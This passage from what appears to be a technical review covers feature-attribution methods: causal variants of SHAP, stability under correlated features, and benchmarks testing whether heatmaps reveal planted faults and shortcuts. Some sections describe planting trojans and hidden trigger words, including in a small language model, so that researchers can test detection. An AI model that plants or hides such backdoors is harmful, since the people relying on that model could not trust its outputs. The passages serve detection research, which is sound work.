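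This is one reason researchers disagree about how SHAP should fill in absent features. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, because the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for managing risk, because the interventional one evaluates the model on implausible inputs. The observational version gives the two copies zero, but it can still give credit to suppressors. In the sensor example with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2, it gives 0.12 to x₁ and 0.88 to x₂. That is reasonable if x₁ is already known, because knowing x₂ as well shows that y = 1, but it doesn't mean that x₂ is associated with y.

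The property seems right as a requirement when the goal is to list variables associated with an outcome, but it is too strict as a general definition of a correct attribution, because attributions that correctly answer other questions can violate it.

### Colliders and causal context

Suppressors have a causal explanation, which Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate with a blood test. A patient ignores the doctor's instruction not to eat breakfast. The patient's blood glucose is

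G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this simulated population 15% have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who has it.

Suppose the reading is 130. If C = 20, the probability of diabetes is 99%. At C = 60 it falls to 21%, and at C = 100 it is below 0.1%. A big breakfast explains the high reading, which makes diabetes less likely. As a result, Shapley values tend to be negative for large breakfasts, as if carbohydrates protected people from diabetes.

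Glucose is a collider here, meaning that two other variables, diabetes and breakfast, both cause it. Diabetes and breakfast are independent in the population but associated among people with the same glucose reading. The same mechanism makes x₂ useful in the sensor example, where x₁ is a collider of the signal and the interference.

Colliders can also reverse the sign of an informative feature's attribution. Martin and Haufe simulate patients in whom a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes affect two measures of blood sugar. The Shapley values give high BMI a negative relevance. The statistical association property does not rule this out, because BMI is associated with diabetes and may therefore have a non-zero score of either sign.

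Their remedy, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context"), keeps the averaging over sets of features but changes what each step measures. Ordinary Shapley values, in the form they consider, ask how much learning feature Xⱼ changes the expected outcome when one has observed the features in a set S. The new version uses

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where do(S) means that someone sets the features in S to their values instead of observing them. If a doctor forced the patient's glucose to 130, the reading would reveal nothing about breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast then gets a score of zero. Glucose keeps its credit, including the credit for what it reveals once breakfast is known.

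The difference also shows in the sensor example. In both columns of the table, y = 1 and the model's output is 1.

| Method | Scores of x₁ and x₂ at (3, 2) | Scores of x₁ and x₂ at (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 3 and −2 | −1 and 2 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.998 and 0.002 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.998 and 0 | 0.12 and 0 |

The cc-Shapley scores at (−1, −2) add up to only 0.12, so the method does not satisfy completeness. Martin and Haufe accept this as a consequence of treating the feature under study differently from its context. They observe Xⱼ instead of setting it because setting a symptom never changes the disease. If they set every feature, glucose would score zero too.

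Calculating the scores requires knowing which variables cause which, and one generally can't learn this from the data. The score of 0.12 for x₁ depends on the assumption that x₂ is the interference itself, so that setting x₂ changes x₁. If x₂ is only the reading on a gauge, setting it doesn't change x₁, and the same formula gives x₁ a score of −0.76. The recorded data are identical in the two cases. Martin and Haufe rule out the gauge case by assuming that no unrecorded variable causes several of the recorded ones, and researchers have to justify that assumption from what they know about the sensors.

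They also test the method on measurements of eight proteins whose causal network biologists had already worked out. For predictions of the level of one protein, PKA, ordinary Shapley values gave another, PKC, a mixed or negative relevance, although the association between the two was slightly positive. The new scores for PKC stayed slightly positive. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, since nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features there are more than ten million combinations of a feature and a context, and the method's basic form requires fitting models for each one. The method can't be used on images, because a given pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next.

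*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns the causal graph from the data, to avoid the need for expert knowledge. The algorithm removes links between variables that are independent given others, then works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can. But independence tests can't always determine the direction. If the data contain only two correlated variables, the tests give the same result whichever one is the cause. Causal SHAP also measures only causal influence on the target, so it gives zero to any feature with no causal path to it. A blood test that detects a disease perfectly would get zero, because the test result doesn't cause the disease.

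### Correlated features and equally good models

Even without colliders, correlated features can make a feature ranking depend on the training run. Suppose a model predicts plant growth from two equally accurate thermometers in one greenhouse. One training run might give thermometer A a weight of 0.7 and thermometer B a weight of 0.3. Another run might swap the weights, and that model would predict growth equally well because the thermometers are interchangeable.

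Caraker and colleagues prove that in such a situation no ranking can have all of three properties. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution gives it the higher score. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it puts every pair of features in some order, without ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up.)

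Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must put one thermometer above the other, say A above B. Because it is stable, it must use that order for both models. But the model with the swapped weights gives B the higher score, so a faithful ranking must put B above A for that model, which is a contradiction.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that training can produce models that rank the features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues show that this assumption holds when the features are interchangeable and the training procedure favours neither. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee it. In the sensor example, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.71, yet x₁ − x₂ is the only linear model that always outputs y. With one best model, a single ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The theorem is therefore narrower than the claim in the paper's subtitle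 that the three properties are incompatible "under collinearity".

How lopsided can one model's scores be when two features deserve equal credit? For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the errors that remain, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the features. Whichever feature the first tree uses absorbs the signal that the two share. The other can contribute only the part of itself that the first does not predict, which has a share 1 − ρ² of its variance. For ρ = 0.9 the ratio is 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3, so one of two equally good features would seem five times as important as the other.

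Real models had less extreme ratios at the same correlation. Measured by how often the trees split on each feature, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split, 1.30 for trees three levels deep and 2.49 for trees ten levels deep. The formula is a better guide to the direction of the problem than to its size, because it assumes that each tree extracts all the signal from the feature it uses, which real trees don't do. The instability appears to be common, since Caraker and colleagues found it in 68% of 77 public datasets.

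Their solution is to train many models (they recommend at least 25) and average the SHAP scores. Interchangeable features then get nearly equal scores, and the analyst reports a tie unless the difference is larger than chance would explain. The ranking becomes stable, but it is no longer complete and no longer describes any particular model. Suppose a bank's deployed model relies almost wholly on income, while other training runs would have relied on a correlated debt ratio. The average shows a tie, which is a fair summary of what the data support but a poor explanation of why the deployed model rejected an applicant. Anyone debugging that model needs its own scores, whether or not they are stable across other models.

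Grouping the features takes less work. An analyst can treat both thermometers as one feature called "temperature" and give the pair a single score, but that score gives no information about the individual features. This is harmless for two thermometers, but not if the group contains a shortcut and a legitimate feature that correlates with it, because the developer then can't see which one the model uses.

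Observational SHAP has a similar effect within a single model, since it shares credit among correlated features. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, and trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP. On loan data, they instead asked which features would change the model's prediction, and interventional SHAP did much better. In the gene experiment, sharing credit would also give some to inactive genes that correlate with active ones, so the ranking is a list of candidates for further tests.

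### When an attribution has a causal meaning

Under some conditions, a score does measure a causal effect. The clearest link is partial dependence, which sets one feature to a chosen value for everyone in the data and averages the model's outputs. Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observed that statisticians use the same formula to estimate a causal effect from observational data by adjusting for other variables. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP score is its partial dependence at the person's value minus the average over the population, so the conditions that justify a causal reading of partial dependence also justify one for the score. If the model includes interactions between features, SHAP sets groups of features as well as single ones, and the conditions must hold for each group.

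One condition is that the model must accurately predict the average outcome for the combinations of values that the calculation creates. Nothing guarantees this if some of those combinations never occur in the data, as with the two copies above.

The other conditions concern the world and are known as the back-door criterion. The remaining features must account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and none of them may be an effect of the feature. The sensor model violates the criterion because x₁ is an effect of the interference. Its partial dependence falls by 1 for each unit of x₂, although more interference doesn't change the signal. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) stresses that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the criterion. High accuracy doesn't show that it holds either, since the sensor model is always right.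 Applied papers that interpret scores causally often don't address the criterion.

A researcher must also decide whether to measure a feature's direct effect or its total effect. Suppose that a drug dose x₁ improves health directly but worsens a side effect x₂, with health = x₁ − 2x₂ and x₂ equal to x₁ plus noise. A model of health that includes both features has a weight of +1 on the dose, which is the dose's direct effect when the side effect is held fixed. But giving a patient one more unit of the drug also raises the side effect by one, so the total change in health is 1 − 2 = −1. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) finds that direct and total effects can differ qualitatively, as they do here, so it plots them separately. To get the total effect from an ordinary attribution, the researcher has to leave the side effect out of the model.

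Random assignment makes the conditions much easier to meet. If a trial assigns doses at random, the dose has no common cause with the outcome. If an accurate model is then trained on the dose and on features measured before treatment, its score for the dose estimates the causal effect of a patient's dose on the expected outcome, compared with the doses that others received. Randomizing the dose does not give the scores for age and weight a causal meaning, because nobody assigned those at random.

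## Tests on models with deliberately planted faults

Proofs and toy models show which inferences from an attribution can fail, but not how often they fail for trained networks. To measure this, experimenters train models with planted faults. For example, they put a watermark on every training photograph of one bird species, check that the trained model relies on the watermark, and then see whether the heatmap highlights it.

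It is easy to skip the middle step, checking that the network uses the planted signal. If another signal predicts the labels equally well, the network may not use the planted one, and a heatmap that doesn't highlight it is then correct. Several of the results below depend on how well the experimenters ruled this out.

### Random weights

The crudest planted fault destroys what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. If a method's heatmap stays the same throughout, it doesn't depend on what the model learned, so it can't help find faults in what was learned. In a second test, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network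 trained on the true labels.

The input gradient changed substantially in both tests. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to score coarse regions of the image at the network's last convolutional layer, changed too. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training data.

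The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. The outline remained because the method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, every non-zero score must fall on the digit, even in a random network, so a viewer learns nothing about the model from seeing the digit highlighted.

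Passing these tests is only weak evidence that a method works. A method that computed the gradient and then scrambled the pixels in a fixed order would pass because its output changes with the weights, but its heatmaps would be useless.

Failing the test also doesn't prove that a method is faulty. In many photographs most of the edges belong to the main object, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, and similar heatmaps may be correct for both. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) avoids this problem by using images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps differed clearly from those of a random network, so it passed, as did the gradient. This may be because the early layers, which Guided Backpropagation does respond to, had learned to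 filter out the other object.

In December 2025 Méloux and colleagues turned the comparison with a random network into a statistical test. The "dead salmon" of their title is a fish that neuroscientists put in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. For AI, the proposed null hypothesis is that the explanation could equally have come from a network with random weights. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, measures how well each explanation fits its network (T), and calculates

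p = (1 + number of random networks whose T is at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper's experiments use probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but they were not significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer.

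For attribution, Méloux and colleagues suggest using the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions as T. But in a linear model, a feature's weight times its value is exactly the effect of setting the feature to zero, whether the weights are trained or random. The correlation is therefore 1 for every network, and a perfectly faithful method gets p = 1, the worst possible result. Comparing each random network's scores with the effects measured in the trained network would be better. A method that ignores the weights would then get the same correlation for every network and fail, while a faithful method would get its highest correlation with the trained network's own scores. Even so, Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar".

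### Four faults that developers might meet

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted more realistic faults and tried 15 attribution methods on them. For the first fault, a background shortcut, they trained a small network to tell birds from dogs on images with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network had learned the shortcut, since it matched 97% of backgrounds to the right animal even when the images contained no animals.

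They scored the heatmaps by structural similarity, which compares the visual patterns in two images. Identical images score 1, and a heatmap of random noise scored almost exactly 0. The strict reference was an ideal heatmap with all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against this reference, and the other two scored below 0.08. The relaxed reference was each method's own heatmap for the background alone, with the animal's shape cut out. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the relaxed reference.

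Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify this fault, but the relaxed reference largely measures a method's consistency with itself. A method that only traced edges could score well, because it would highlight the bamboo in the same way with or without a dog in front of it. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.82, almost the same as the gradient's 0.83, although it had failed the random-weights test. VarGrad, a variant of the gradient, had the highest score on the relaxed reference (0.98) and one of the two lowest on the strict one (0.075). A more informative comparison would show how much the heatmaps change when the model does not use the background.

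For the second fault, they flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They compared each mislabelled image's heatmap with the one for the same image from a model trained on its correct label. The two heatmaps were nearly the same, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer could not have used them to find the wrong labels.

Flaws in the methods may not fully explain this result. The model's accuracy on the training images was 93.2%. If that figure counts the false labels as right answers, the model's predictions differed from 6.8% of the labels, so it may have failed to learn up to two-thirds of the false ones. An unchanged heatmap would be correct for those images. Even when a model has memorised a false label, it may use the same pixels of the dog to predict "bird". A wrong label is a fault in the data, and there is no obvious way to show it with a score for each pixel.

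The third fault was the accidental loss of trained weights, simulated in a larger network as in the 2018 test. Guided Backpropagation again failed to react when the upper layers lost their weights, and so did several related methods, including one version of LRP. Other researchers had already proved that this happens because these methods keep mostly positive contributions as they work backwards, and multiplying many positive matrices produces nearly the same pattern whatever the starting point. For example, if each of four layers applies the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), a signal that starts as (1, 0) ends as (41, 40), and one that starts as (0, 1) ends as (40, 41). The two look almost identical once they are rescaled for display.

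The fourth fault was an input of a kind the model had never seen. Adebayo and colleagues took pictures of clothing and compared heatmaps from a model trained on clothing with heatmaps from models trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on general photographs. For the gradient, the similarity was between 0.57 and 0.70, but the pixel rankings were essentially uncorrelated. Someone looking at the heatmaps could easily miss the fault, although comparing the rankings by computer would reveal it. That comparison requires a second model trained on the right kind of data, and a developer who had one would probably use it in place of the faulty model. In the accompanying user study, participants relied mainly on the models' predictions rather than the heatmaps.

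### Forcing the model to use the artefact

Zhou and colleagues object that the background test has no valid ground truth. They trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate on the background alone, the animal alone and both together. A heatmap that puts some attribution on the dog may therefore be right, and a strict score of 0.70 may be too low. Cutting out the animal also leaves some information about it, because the hole is dog-shaped.

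Their remedy is to make every feature except the planted one useless for predicting the label. They take photographs of two similar bird species and assign each photograph a new label by tossing a coin. Then they add an artefact, such as a watermark, to all photographs with the positive label. The birds no longer help predict the label, so a model that ignores the artefact can only guess. The probability of guessing at least 95% of 200 test labels correctly is less than one in 10⁴³, so a model that accurate must be using the artefact.

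A model can also use the absence of an artefact. If a watermark appears at the top of positive images and at the bottom of negative ones, the model may check only the top. A heatmap that highlights the empty top of a negative image would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct anywhere in the region where an artefact could have appeared.

Researchers trained 100 networks with five kinds of artefact: blur around the edges of the photograph, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels, and a watermark. About 70 of the networks reached 95% accuracy. For these, they divided the sum of the absolute attribution scores inside the artefact's region by the total for the whole image. An accurate heatmap should give a result close to 100% however small the region is, while a random heatmap would give a share equal to the region's share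 of the image.

None of the five methods came consistently close to 100%. SHAP was the best, with an average of 69% on regions that covered 40% of the image. That makes a pixel inside the region about 3.3 times as important, on average, as one outside. The results also varied greatly between artefacts:

- SHAP did best with watermarks. Its share rose steadily as the network became more accurate during training, and also when the watermark's text was larger. For other combinations of method and artefact, these trends were weak or inconsistent.
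- The methods often located a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence. LIME, for instance, can easily cover up a watermark, but it can't create one by switching patches off.
- No method reliably found the less visible artefacts, which are the ones a developer is most likely to overlook.

A share below 100% does not always mean that the method is wrong. High accuracy guarantees that a model uses the artefact, but the model may also use the rest of the photograph. Suppose its output is 10a + b, where a is 1 with the artefact and −1 without it, and b is a number between −9 and 9 that the model computes from the rest of the photograph. The sign of the output is always right. If a = 1 and b = 4.5, a faithful attribution gives the artefact 10/14.5, or 69%. Training on random labels is unlikely to produce a large b unless the model memorises individual photographs,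 so the methods probably cause most of the shortfall. The experimenters could check this by swapping the rest of the photograph and measuring how much the output changes.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. They trained a network with attention on these reviews. Such a network combines words using weights that it computes for each sentence, and many researchers read those weights as attributions. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles, but these received only 8.6% of the attention while making up 7.9% of the words. This may be partly because the network mixes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention, so a high weight on "beer" may reflect the "the" in front of it.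 Even so, a developer who read the weights as measures of importance would have missed the fault.

### Hidden triggers and an edge detector

The artefacts in the last experiment covered large parts of the image. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested smaller ones in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted trojans, which are hidden rules that make a model give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a trigger. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the model label it "bullfrog" about 96% of the time. Each patch trigger like this one was a square covering about 8% of the image.

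They then tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the triggers, and measured the correlation between each heatmap and a map of the trigger's true position. They used an edge detector as the baseline. Only occlusion beat it consistently across 100 images and two network architectures. Five other methods, including the gradient, LIME and one version of SHAP, were modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten were not.

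This result is poor, given that the test favoured the methods. The model had learned the triggers very strongly, and every image contained one. Casper and colleagues stress that a real developer may have no such image. But the scoring may have made some methods look worse than they are. If half of the pixels in the patch score +1, half score −1 and everything else scores 0, the correlation with the patch's position is zero, even though the heatmap marks the patch exactly. Methods with signed scores risk this cancellation. The software that Casper and colleagues used reports the gradient as absolute values by default, which may be why the gradient did better than the signed product of gradient and input. Occlusion may have benefited from covering whole squares at a time, because the triggers were also squares. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion has trouble with very small features,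 very large features and groups of features.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand, so that they know what each model uses. Each network has one kind of behaviour, and the benchmark checks whether an attribution method describes it correctly. On a simple weighted sum, all the methods were accurate or very nearly so. They were less accurate when one feature cancels another, as when a normal temperature is no longer reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.

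For example, suppose a model outputs x − 10c, or zero if that is negative. With x = 1, c = 1 and a baseline of zero, the output is zero all along the path from the baseline to the input, so Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero. The Shapley calculation also includes the case of x without c, where the output is 1, so it gives ½ to x and −½ to c. In the benchmark's version of this test, the mean squared error was 0.175 for Integrated Gradients and 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling orders of the features. KernelSHAP, which estimates the same values by fitting a linear model to sampled inputs, had an error of 0.470. Two programs that estimate Shapley values can therefore give quite different results, depending on how accurate their estimates are.

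The benchmark also exposed a fault in the attribution software itself. A popular library's version of the DeepLIFT method applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, which gave it an average error of 62.9 on a test where the correct procedure has an error of zero.

Its image tests include a comparison missing from the bird-and-dog experiment, between a dataset in which every shape appears equally often on every background and one in which the background helps to predict the shape. For a convolutional network, about 95% of the attribution was on the shape when the background was useless for prediction, and about 50% when it was helpful. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, the share dropped only from about 70% to between 49% and 58%. The methods therefore responded to the shortcut in both architectures. But about 30% of the transformer's attribution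 was on the background even when the background was useless, so a developer who saw only that heatmap might well raise a false alarm.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. They made two versions, one of which responds to the trigger more reliably. The table gives the approximate share of the attribution that fell on the trigger word. This share can be negative because attribution scores can be negative.

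| Method | More reliable version | Less reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

Removing one word at a time is the text equivalent of occlusion, and it found the trigger perfectly in the more reliable version. The test suits this method well because a single word controls the response and no second copy can take its place. Integrated Gradients probably did badly because the path from a word to a blank passes through points that correspond to no word, and the model's behaviour at those points may be largely unrelated to its behaviour on text. The low scores in the last column are harder to interpret, because when a model follows its planted rule less reliably, a low score could mean that the method missed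 the trigger or that the trigger had less effect.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend such tests to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They generate data from separate parts, such as a bird's wings, and define each part's true importance as how much the model's output falls when they remove it. Because the data are synthetic, removing a part leaves no hole or other artefact. They tested nine widely used methods and report significant limitations. However, their definition fixes in advance what an attribution should measure. By this standard, the Shapley values of 3 and 3 for the product x₁x₂ would rank the inputs correctly but be the wrong size.

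These benchmarks mostly test methods that are years old, so they give little evidence that newer ones do better. One recent improvement addresses a problem with the masking that LIME and SHAP rely on. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly detects a brain tumour but switches to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. Attribution scores computed from such predictions partly reflect the model's reaction to the black squares. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a simple linear correction to its outputs so that predictions on masked images match those on the full images.

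With this correction, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest better preserved the original prediction on their own. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't come from a test on planted faults. The correction also learns to restore the original prediction when the masked part was important, so it might hide some real dependence. Running it on Zhou and colleagues' watermarked bird images would show whether it helps find a shortcut.

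### Which faults a heatmap can show

Attribution is most likely to reveal a planted fault when the model relies heavily on something compact, visible and separate from the object it is supposed to recognise, such as a watermark in a corner or a trigger word in a prompt. Even then, the results depend heavily on the method. Methods that remove part of the input and measure the effect have done well.

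A fault in the object's appearance is much harder to recognise. In Zhou and colleagues' test with a darkened centre, the bird is usually in the darkened region. A perfect heatmap would highlight the middle of the photograph, and the developer would conclude that the model was relying on the bird. The experimenters can count this heatmap as correct because they know about the darkening, but it doesn't show whether the model used the brightness or the shape of the beak.

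A heatmap also helps little when a model makes a mistake because something is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a two-class model that learned to rely on a patch planted in its training images. When the model misclassified a test image without the patch, Grad-CAM could not show the cause, because there was no patch to highlight. A method that scores the pixels of training images did highlight the patch, and gave it more weight when more of the training images contained it.

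It's less clear how strong a dependence must be before a heatmap shows it, since most of these experiments use faults that the model relies on almost completely. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents 130 image models with 18 types of planted dependence, such as on colour, background or demographic cues, and each model has a setting for the strength of the dependence. The paper uses these models to test an automated investigator, but researchers could also lower the strength and record when each attribution method no longer reveals the dependence.

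Someone who already suspects a particular watermark can check for it without a heatmap, so for them a planted fault is mainly useful for testing the attribution method before relying on it elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before examining the real model, in which developers train other models that must use a known artefact and check that the chosen method highlights it. A developer worried about hospital tags could try tags of several sizes and positions. Including some models that don't use the tags would show how often the method wrongly highlights them.

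## Tests for shortcuts not known in advance

Attribution would be most useful for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects, but tests of this use are much harder to pass. Experimenters who planted a watermark know where to look and can score the heatmap in that region alone. A developer who doesn't know about the shortcut has to pick it out from everything the heatmap highlights. The developer can miss it, or can be misled by a false alarm when the heatmap highlights a watermark that the model ignores. A test that includes only models that use a shortcut can measure misses but not false alarms.

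### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured both kinds of error. They planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. Each shortcut marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, which the networks sorted into five age groups, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

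To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, they calculated its spurious score. They took images that lacked the shortcut and that the network did not assign to the class the shortcut marked, added the shortcut, and measured the share that the network then assigned to that class. A network that scored above 0.85 counted as a shortcut model. A clean model had to score below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class.

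They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. The ideal heatmap highlights only the shortcut.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
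|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag known: shortcut model and ideal, tagged images | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag unknown: shortcut and clean models, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: shortcut and clean models, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm: clean model and ideal, tagged images | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur known | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
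| Blur unknown | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm for blur: shortcut and clean models | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When the experimenters knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, the heatmaps resembled the ideal one moderately well, and the results for stripes were similar. For blur, the resemblance was weak or absent, which fits the earlier finding that attribution does worst on artefacts people can hardly see. The size of the drop is uncertain because another table in the appendix, which seems to report the same comparison for blur, gives 0.70 for the gradient and 0.92 for Guided Backpropagation.

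Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) were more optimistic about known shortcuts. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, they reported that SHAP reliably detected artificial shortcuts in chest X-rays. But they had also planted the shortcuts themselves, so their result doesn't show what a developer who didn't know about them would have found.

The false-alarm figures are more worrying. On tagged hand X-rays, the gradient heatmap of a clean model scored 0.56 against the ideal, not far below the shortcut model's 0.65. On the dog photographs, the clean model scored higher than the shortcut model, 0.76 to 0.71. A developer could hardly use such heatmaps to tell which model relied on the tag.

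However, these scores probably exaggerate how much a clean model's heatmap highlights the tag, because the ideal heatmap is blank except at the tag and structural similarity counts matching blank areas as agreement. Some of the highlighting may also be correct, because a tag may change a clean model's probabilities without changing its predicted class, and the spurious score would not detect that.

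### What weak similarity shows

The unknown-shortcut measure compares the heatmaps of a shortcut model and a clean one on images that don't contain the shortcut. If the heatmaps look alike, a developer can't tell from them that anything is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. But the gradient scored 0.37, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so its heatmaps for the two models differed considerably even with no tag in the image. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.75, produced nearly identical heatmaps.

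The low score doesn't show that the gradient works either, because two clean networks that start from different random weights may also have dissimilar heatmaps. If their similarity is typically 0.8, the difference between a shortcut model and a clean one is a strong warning, but if it is typically 0.37, a developer can learn nothing from that difference. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, so they could have measured this, but their tables don't include the comparison. Their conclusion therefore depends more on their user study, in which participants who hadn't been told about the shortcut did not conclusively reject the faulty models.

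The measure also combines two conditions that make the tag harder to find: the developer doesn't know about it, and none of the inspected images contains it. In practice, the second condition is often false. If a hospital prints tags on its X-rays, test images from that hospital have them too, and a developer who browses the heatmaps will come across some. It then matters whether the tag stands out in those heatmaps and whether it would have stood out anyway.

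A heatmap can sometimes reveal a shortcut even in pictures that don't contain it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on pictures of cats and cars, with a small white square in the top-left corner of every car picture. Grad-CAM highlighted that corner even in pictures without the square, where its absence is also a clue to the class. This is one small demonstration with the square in a fixed position, and a mark that could appear anywhere would leave no such sign in pictures without it.

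### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first tested the unknown-shortcut measure itself, using artificial heatmaps for networks that tell hearts from ovals, with a vertical stripe as the shortcut. The ideal heatmaps highlighted the stripe or its usual position for shortcut models and the shape for clean ones. These scored 0.991 for similarity, while heatmaps of random noise scored 0.996, so an excellent method and a useless one are practically indistinguishable on this measure.

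This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who found that two images of random noise have a similarity of almost zero. Both results can be correct, because structural similarity depends on the scale of the values. The part of the formula that compares patterns is

(2σ_xy + c) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + c)

where σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances of the two images, σ_xy is their covariance, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For images on a scale from 0 to 1, c is usually 0.0009. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero. If its standard deviation is 0.1, the expression equals 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.04. If someone multiplies both heatmaps by 0.01, it rises to 0.998, although the patterns are the same as before. A figure such as 0.37 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what random heatmaps score after the same scaling.

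As an alternative, Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a single heatmap whether the network behind it used a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on new images and the remaining 60 networks. A classifier that found nothing useful in the heatmaps would be right 50% of the time.

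For networks that classified simple flat shapes, the classifier using Integrated Gradients heatmaps was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise added to the whole picture. On a second dataset of coloured three-dimensional shapes, its accuracy was between 99% and 100%.

The most relevant results here are for pictures without the shortcut, where accuracy was 84% to 90% for flat shapes from the marked class but only 59% to 69% for shapes from other classes. Accuracy was higher for the marked class perhaps because the heatmap showed the network responding to the shortcut's usual position. But a developer can examine many heatmaps from one model. If errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 heatmaps with an accuracy of 60% each would be right about 98% of the time. Errors from the same network are probably related,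 so the real gain would be smaller.

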